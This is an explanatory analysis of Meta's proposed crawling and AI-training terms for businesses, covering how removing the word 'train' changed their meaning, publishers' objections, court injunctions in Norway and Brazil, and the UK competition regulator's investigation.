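The publisher has the better argument if Meta trains a general-purpose model, because Meta would have to claim that "develop" includes training and that the product limit covers such a model. Meta's argument is better for a model that writes ads, since that product is plainly within the limit and permission to develop it would be of little use without permission to train it.

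### What counts as an advertising or business product

The News/Media Alliance pointed out that Meta had not defined "advertising and business products". Several of Meta's AI tools could fall within the phrase:

- Tools that make or change ads. A digital agency cited in Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, found that Meta's AI had translated ad copy, added extra links, and generated images and carousels from brands' own photos. In some campaigns nobody had switched these features on.
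- AI agents in Ads Manager, the dashboard where advertisers run their campaigns.
- Business Agents, a set of AI tools that the planned terms incorporated by reference, according to the alliance.
- The Muse agent, at least when Meta offers it to small businesses.
- The models that choose which ads to show. Meta calls one of them, GEM, a foundation model, a term the industry also uses for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

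All of these fit an ordinary reading of the phrase, and a newspaper's articles could help with several of them. Well-edited prose is good training material for a model that writes ads. An agent that answers a restaurant's customers could draw on the Gazette's review of the restaurant, and they might then have no reason to open it.

Some evidence also supports a narrower reading. The edited sentence closely resembles Meta's description of its advertising crawler, Meta-ExternalAds, so Meta's lawyers may have been describing what that crawler already did. This fits Meta's claim that it was not changing how it used crawlers and makes a hidden plan to train chatbots seem less likely. But the crawler's description appears in developer documentation, which does not define the terms used in the contract.

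Stone's explanation is harder to fit into the edited wording. On 16 October he wrote on X that Meta wanted accurate product information for "on-platform ad and content recommendations", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's Associated Press story. Ad recommendations are clearly part of advertising. But content recommendations usually determine which unpaid posts and videos appear in someone's feed, and most people would not call the feed an advertising or business product. Either Meta wanted to use crawled pages for something the edited sentence did not clearly cover, or it understood that sentence more broadly than an ordinary reader would.

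Meta AI is another borderline case. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records that Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads. Meta could therefore argue that the assistant is partly an advertising product. The argument is weak because a newspaper's crossword also attracts readers for advertisers, yet it isn't an advertising product. If supplying data for ads were enough, nearly everything Meta makes would qualify, and the new limit would have almost no effect.

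Shared models would cause more trouble than definitions, because AI companies commonly train one large model and adapt it for many products. Suppose Meta trained a model on the Gazette's articles to write ads, then used the same model in Meta AI. The Gazette could argue that Meta had used its articles to develop a consumer chatbot, which the edited sentence did not allow. Meta could answer that it had used the articles once, for a permitted purpose, and had since used only the model. The wording quoted in the alliance's letter does not resolve this. Even if the Gazette won, removing its articles' influence might require Meta to retrain the model. The alliance had this kind of problem in mind when it called the harm "practically impossible to undo" once Meta had built publishers' content into its products.

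### Five uses before and after the edit

The table below applies both versions to five things Meta might do with the Gazette's website. This is an analysis of the wording, not a legal ruling or the experts' own findings. It assumes the Gazette has validly accepted the terms and owns the content. For the edited version, it uses the verbs the alliance quoted.

| Use | Original version | Edited version | Reason |
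|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the price of a subscription for an ad | Allowed | Allowed | This is Meta's stated purpose, and keeping an ad accurate is part of maintaining an advertising product |
| Training a model that writes ads | Allowed | Arguable, with Meta in the stronger position | The product is within the new limit, but Meta would have to rely on "develop" or "improve" |
| Training a general-purpose model | Allowed, on the more natural reading of "Meta Company Products" | Arguable, with the Gazette in the stronger position | Meta would need a broad reading of the verb, and would have to show that the model serves advertising or business products |
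| Quoting an article in a Meta AI answer | Arguable | Not covered | "Provide" gave Meta some basis for this, but a consumer assistant is not naturally an advertising or business product |
| Storing the Gazette's archive | Allowed | Allowed | The crawling clause lets Meta "collect" and "cache" content, and the edit did not touch it |

The edit therefore made a real difference to the two uses that worried publishers most: training a general-purpose model and quoting articles in a chatbot's answers. The alliance understated publishers' gains when it wrote that the revision "changes little".

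But the alliance was right that the wording was vague, because small changes to the facts would change how it applied to some uses. If a hotel's AI agent quoted the Gazette's restaurant guide to a guest, Meta could call the agent a business product and argue that its permission covered the quotation. The permission would not cover training a general-purpose model, however, if Meta never used that model in its advertising or business tools.

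For the row on prices, Meta could have relied on "provide" in the original text, since showing the current price in an ad is part of providing the ad. If the alliance quoted the full list of verbs, the edit removed "provide", and Meta would have to rely on "maintain" for the one use it said it wanted. A court would almost certainly accept that, but the removal would suggest Meta edited the sentence in a hurry.

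Storage matters most for the Gazette's bargaining position. Meta could have kept a copy of the archive for advertising research while it negotiated an AI training licence with the Gazette. The Gazette could still have sold permission to train, but Meta would no longer have needed to pay for access to the back issues.

### Meta's assurance about robots.txt

Meta responded to much of this by saying that publishers could keep its crawlers out. When it postponed the terms on 23 October, a spokesperson told Reuters that Meta would make clear that content owners could still use robots.txt to signal their preferences. Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, replied that this described Meta's practice, not the contract. The preview text did not mention robots.txt.

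If Meta always followed the file, the assurance would have protected publishers better than the edit did, because Meta cannot train a model on a page it has never copied. But compliance is voluntary, as the lawyer Butterick notes in *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*.

A publisher trying to enforce the assurance would face a problem with its wording. American courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result, but they look for a clear promise, such as "We will obey robots.txt." Telling owners that they can "signal" a preference is not a clear promise, and neither is a statement about Meta's plans.

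Companies' standard contracts also commonly state that the written terms are the whole agreement. Where such a clause applies, it is hard for a customer to add a promise from a press email or a post on X to the contract. A court could still use the statements to interpret unclear wording, but the crawling clause was not obviously unclear about robots.txt, because it authorised crawling and did not mention the file.

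Public statements still offer some protection, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order, so the company has good reason to be careful about what it tells the press. But the agency decides which cases to bring, and publishers cannot sue under that law themselves. A promise in the contract would at least have given the Gazette its own claim.

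Topic said in the 26 October report, as quoted by Abu-Fadel, that publishers "don't need more PR statements or explanations". Grimmelmann doubted that another three weeks would make Meta's position clearer. Meta had said it wanted the time to explain "what's changing and what's not", and had announced no new wording. Topic and Grimmelmann's impatience was reasonable, since Meta's explanation would not have been part of the contract publishers agreed to.

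### The sentence that was missing

Meta could have settled the argument about robots.txt by adding a sentence such as "Meta will follow the robots.txt file of every site it visits under this section, and will use only crawlers that it has publicly identified." The first half would have made the public assurance binding, and the second would have addressed the alliance's complaint that the terms did not limit scraping to identified bots.

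Meta may have had a practical reason to avoid such a sentence. Two of its crawlers may already bypass the file, one for security checks and the other at a user's request, and a promise without exceptions would have put Meta in breach whenever either did so. But its lawyers could have written both exceptions into the sentence, and publishers would probably have accepted an exception for scam checks more readily than no promise at all.

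Publishers that advertise generally need to admit Meta's advertising crawler, so a promise about robots.txt would not have been enough for them. The Gazette would have had to let the crawler in and rely on the sentence on how Meta could use content to prevent training. That sentence needed wording such as "Meta will not use this content to train AI models, except models used only to select, create or measure advertising." This would have let Meta keep improving its ad systems and ended the arguments over "develop", "improve" and shared models. If Meta also wanted to train its business agents on the pages, it would at least have had to tell publishers.

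In its letter, the alliance asked to discuss which products and uses Meta had in mind, which bots it would send, and how it would respect registration walls, paywalls and robots.txt. It also wanted publishers to be able to opt in to scraping separately from their use of Meta's business products. Its best argument was that if the terms really were "not about scraping news sites", as Meta had said publicly, Meta should have no objection to writing that into them.

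Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, proposed a broader rule in a comment to Reuters that Rijo quotes. She said any use beyond what a requested service needs should require "separate, express authorisation" from the rights holder. If the Gazette paid to promote a subscription offer, for example, Meta could read the offer page but would need permission to access the archive. This rule would limit copying as well as use, and it fits Meta's stated purpose better than Meta's own edit did, because Meta does not need the archive to read the price of a subscription.

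Höppner's objection would still have applied after most changes to the sentence about use. He called Meta's conduct a potential case for interim measures, which are temporary orders that a competition authority or court can make before it finishes a case. In EU competition cases, the European Commission can impose them when waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Publishers could point to the difficulty of removing their articles from a trained model. But Höppner also suggested that the postponement could affect how courts judged the urgency, because the clause would not apply for another four weeks and so could not yet have harmed anyone.

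## What happened to the terms after the edit

Removing "train" did not satisfy the critics. By 21 October, British politicians and German publishers were calling on regulators to pause the terms before they took effect, according to Tameez's list of Nieman Lab's coverage. Meta postponed the terms two days later and shelved them in early November. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had ruled against the company, and Britain's competition regulator had opened a case.

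### From a delay to a pause

On 23 October, Meta moved the start date for both the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms from 30 October to 20 November. The change looks hurried, since Rijo found that Meta's UK preview page still gave the old date that evening. Meta said it wanted time to explain the terms. The British regulator said in a press release (CMA, 2026) that the delay followed "active engagement" with its staff. The regulator has some interest in taking credit, but it also had the power to fine Meta, unlike most of the critics.

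On 28 October, Stone wrote on X that Meta did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation" with industry groups. Stone added that the consultation might run past 20 November, in which case Meta would delay the terms again.

The CMA treats that post as the start of the pause, while Nieman Lab dates the pause to 5 November. The later date fits better because Stone's promise of a further delay was conditional and the preview was still online on 29 October, the date of the archived copy quoted in News Wire's *Meta shelves business terms that would crawl NZ firms' websites* (2026). On 5 November, Meta took the preview down and posted a notice in its Business Help Center. In it, Meta paused updates to the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, without giving a new date.

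Meta called this a pause, and Rijo (2026), in *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms*, points out that nothing in the notice rules out the return of the same text. Meta did not name the groups it was consulting or set a deadline. It also has a reason to issue new terms, because the package included changes unrelated to crawling, such as one that would have made advertisers solely responsible for edits Meta's AI makes to their ads. Meta could issue those changes without the crawling clause, but it has not said whether it will.

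Rijo, relying on Nieman Lab's quotation of the notice, also observed that it did not mention crawling or publishers. But by 10 November News Wire was reporting that it contained a statement that Meta's crawling practices were unchanged and that site owners could still signal their preferences through robots.txt. Meta may have added this after 5 November. Either way, Meta had already given the press the same assurance, and a help page is not part of the contract.

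### The wording that Meta shelved

Meta's edit deleted "train" from the list of purposes but kept "provide". In the archived preview, as News Wire quotes it, Meta could pull updates from websites "in order to provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products". This had been unclear because the News/Media Alliance quoted the edited list only from "develop" onwards.

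Meta would therefore have kept the wording that best supported showing publishers' content to users, but only within the narrower group of products. That wording would have strengthened its case for letting a restaurant's AI agent quote the Harbour Gazette's review, but would hardly have helped it justify quoting the review in a consumer chatbot.

The purposes also moved. The first version listed them in a separate sentence about use, but in News Wire's quotation they come right after the crawling clause's words about periodic updates. Meta seems to have deleted the sentence about use and added a shorter list of purposes to the crawling clause. That would explain why The Verge reported that a whole sentence had been removed, while Nieman Lab reported a narrower permission.

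The new position makes the limit ambiguous, because Meta could argue that it applies only to updates and not to its first copy of a site. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would be strange for a contract to restrict what Meta does with next week's articles but not with the archive.

### Senators and trade bodies

Tameez reports that at the end of October, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sent letters asking Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to withdraw the terms. Schiff called them "a gross abuse of Meta's power". The letters had no legal force, though Congress can compel testimony through a committee subpoena or change the law.

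The European Publishers Council demanded that Meta get separate authorisation for any use beyond what a requested service needs. Deleting "train" could not have met that demand either, because the council objected to the structure of the permission. The council is a trade body and cannot impose such a rule, but publishers can complain to a regulator. Southern reported that Meta's first delay came amid complaints to regulators in the EU and the UK.

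American publishers had less leverage. Media companies had gone to court in Norway and Brazil, while the American objections came in letters and press statements, which Meta could answer with a postponement. There appeared to be no US lawsuits over the terms by 2 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### The Norwegian injunction

On 28 October, the same day as Stone's promise, the Oslo District Court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court has fully examined the dispute. ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) reports that the order forbids Meta from introducing the disputed changes. The industry had gone to court only that week, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a statement by the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (Mediebedriftene, MBL),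 which coordinated the case.

Reports differ on how many companies took part. The Associated Press gives 180, while Colliander (2026), in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*, counts ten, including the newspaper group Schibsted and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2. Both numbers could be right if the ten are groups acting for the many titles they own. MBL's member newspapers account for about 97% of Norwegian newspaper circulation, so nearly the whole industry backed the case, whichever number is right.

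The companies feared that the terms would let Meta scrape all their journalism, including articles behind paywalls. Meta had declined to answer Nieman Lab on that point.

MBL's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, said the court had agreed that Meta "holds a dominant position in the relevant market" and that the terms were unreasonable. A US publisher making Sobel's tying argument would find dominance the hardest point to prove. But Vindfeld's account comes from the winning side, and the court ruled within days. Courts generally grant interim orders on a provisional view of the evidence, so a full hearing could end differently.

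The Oslo court ruled more than three weeks before the terms were due to take effect. Höppner, the German competition lawyer, had suggested that the postponement could affect how courts judged the urgency of such cases, but the Oslo court still acted.

However, the order blocks only the new terms. Meta cannot use them to claim Norwegian publishers' consent, but as reported, the order does not stop Meta's crawlers from visiting Norwegian news sites as before or cancel permissions in the older contracts.

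### The Brazilian injunction

A court in São Paulo went further on 3 November, in a case brought by the National Association of Newspapers (ANJ) and associations of broadcasters and magazine publishers. Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem suspended part of the planned Commercial Terms and prohibited Meta from collecting or using content from the associations' members without authorisation, including to develop and train AI systems. *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026), a statement by ANJ, describes the order.

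The judge saw signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse. *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos* (Pires, 2026) describes the suspended clause as making a social media account conditional on allowing data collection. The court was therefore addressing the same complaint Sobel had made in the United States, which Meta's deletion of "train" did not resolve.

The order also protects publishers that refuse the new conditions. Meta must keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working, and must not block, restrict or punish anyone for refusing. According to Gama, the fine for disobeying is R$1 million a day, up to R$100 million. That maximum, roughly $20 million, is small for a company of Meta's size. The duty to keep the accounts open probably matters more to a newspaper, because it removes the threat that made the conditions hard to refuse.

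The scope of the ban on collection is less clear because it covers only "unauthorised" use. Meta could argue that a Brazilian newspaper that buys ads has already authorised crawling under the older ad terms. The associations could answer that the judge objected to consent obtained through this kind of standard contract. The injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and that decision may settle the point.

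### The British investigation

The CMA opened its investigation on 30 October, after hearing concerns from the News Media Association, a British publishers' trade body, and the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group. The CMA objects that businesses would have no say in whether or how Meta uses their content, including in its AI features. It suspects that Meta may be imposing unfair trading conditions on thousands of UK businesses that depend on its services to reach customers.

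Meta's pause does not end this case, because the CMA is also looking at Meta's existing terms. According to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026), it will assess whether Meta is dominant in a UK market and, if so, whether its "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms" abuse that position. The case page does not list specific contracts, but it describes them as Meta's terms for businesses using its platforms and services, which is broad enough to include the Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025. If the CMA examines those, its case could cover a crawling permission that Meta already has.

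The CMA has much stronger powers than the senators or the trade bodies:

- It can impose interim measures during the investigation to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest.
- If it provisionally finds an infringement, it can issue a statement of objections, to which Meta may respond before a final decision.
- It can fine a company that has broken the law. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, puts the maximum at 10%, which under UK law means 10% of worldwide turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue, that would be more than $16 billion.

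The CMA expects to spend until January 2027 gathering information, and it may close the case without a decision. It must use the Competition Act 1998, which requires it to prove that Meta is dominant. A newer British regime lets the CMA set rules of conduct for companies it has designated as having "strategic market status", but Meta is not one of them. The CMA's board will consider the next proposals for designation in spring 2027.

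Meta responded, "We welcome the opportunity to explain our approach" (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*). In that statement, Meta neither accepted nor disputed the CMA's concern about choice. The Movement for an Open Web called the investigation and the pause a "significant win", but its representative Tim Cowen warned that technology companies would keep "throwing their weight around" unless regulators quickly made clear that such terms were unacceptable.

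### What the Norwegian publishers want instead

MBL considered Meta's postponement and assurances insufficient. MBL's chief executive, Randi S. Øgrey, made three demands, the Associated Press reported. Each addresses a specific weakness in the planned terms.

| Demand | What Meta's planned terms provided |
|---|---|
| The terms should commit Meta to respecting publishers' reservations against scraping | Permission to crawl, with no mention of robots.txt |
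| Meta should use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary agreement, and pay for it | Permission bundled with the business account, without payment |
| Meta should not marginalise publishers on its platforms if they do not sign the new terms | Anyone who disagreed had to stop using Meta's products for business |

The first demand would burden Meta least if Meta's public statements are accurate, because it would mostly turn the assurance about robots.txt into an obligation. It would also suit Meta's stated purpose. The Gazette could close its archive to Meta's advertising crawler and leave its subscription shop open, so Meta could still read the price of a subscription.

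The second demand is harder to reconcile with Meta's business, because "AI products" could cover many things. If the phrase means Meta AI and similar assistants, Meta has already signed paid agreements of this kind with publishers such as CNN and Le Monde Group. If it also means the models that choose which ads to show, Meta would need a paid contract before one of those models could use a publisher's page, even a page selling subscriptions. A workable version would have to define the products, which the edited clause did not do.

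The European Publishers Council's proposal avoids that problem because it depends on which service the publisher requested, not on whether Meta uses AI. But as reported, it does not require payment. The Norwegian demand does, so it better addresses the worry that free permission would undercut the licensing market.

The third demand is the hardest to enforce. A publisher would notice at once if Meta closed its Page, but not if Meta's ranking software began showing its posts to slightly fewer people. Traffic also falls for ordinary reasons, so the publisher could struggle to prove that Meta was punishing it. The Brazilian order forbids restrictions as well as blocking and attaches a fine, but anyone claiming a breach would have the same difficulty proving it. Without some such protection, however, the second demand would mean little, because an agreement is hardly voluntary if a newspaper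 would lose its readers by refusing it.

### What binds business accounts now

The older terms remain in force. On 8 November, Rijo noted that there were no reports that the courts had lifted their injunctions or that the CMA had closed its case. On 10 November, News Wire reported that Meta had not given a new start date or said whether the wording would change.

What a business has already allowed Meta to do therefore depends on which of its products the business uses:

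| Business | Permission to crawl under the older terms |
|---|---|
| A newspaper that has a Facebook Page and has never advertised | None in the 2024 Commercial Terms |
| A newspaper that buys ads through Meta's self-serve tools | Its domains and web addresses, including for AI training, under the August 2025 ad terms |
| An advertiser that makes ads with Meta's generative AI tools | Also the addresses it supplies, in connection with its ads |

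The pause helps the newspaper in the first row because Meta has no contractual permission to crawl its site and would have to defend any copying on other grounds, such as fair use. The pause does not stop the crawling, so a newspaper that wants to keep Meta's crawlers out still has to use robots.txt or a technical barrier.

Advertisers gained less, because the pause left the older ad terms in place. Southern reported that those terms, which many businesses have already accepted, permit crawling for training. Meta removed the word "train", which had caused the outcry in October, from new terms that never took effect.

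Safeguards against Meta reviving the terms vary by country. In Norway, Meta could not introduce the disputed changes unless the court lifted or overturned its order. In Brazil, the order protects the three associations' members until judgment. Elsewhere, the pause depends on Meta's own decision and Stone's promise to consult first. The CMA could impose interim measures in Britain if Meta tried again, but it had announced none when it opened the case. In the United States, no court or regulator had ordered Meta to keep the old terms.
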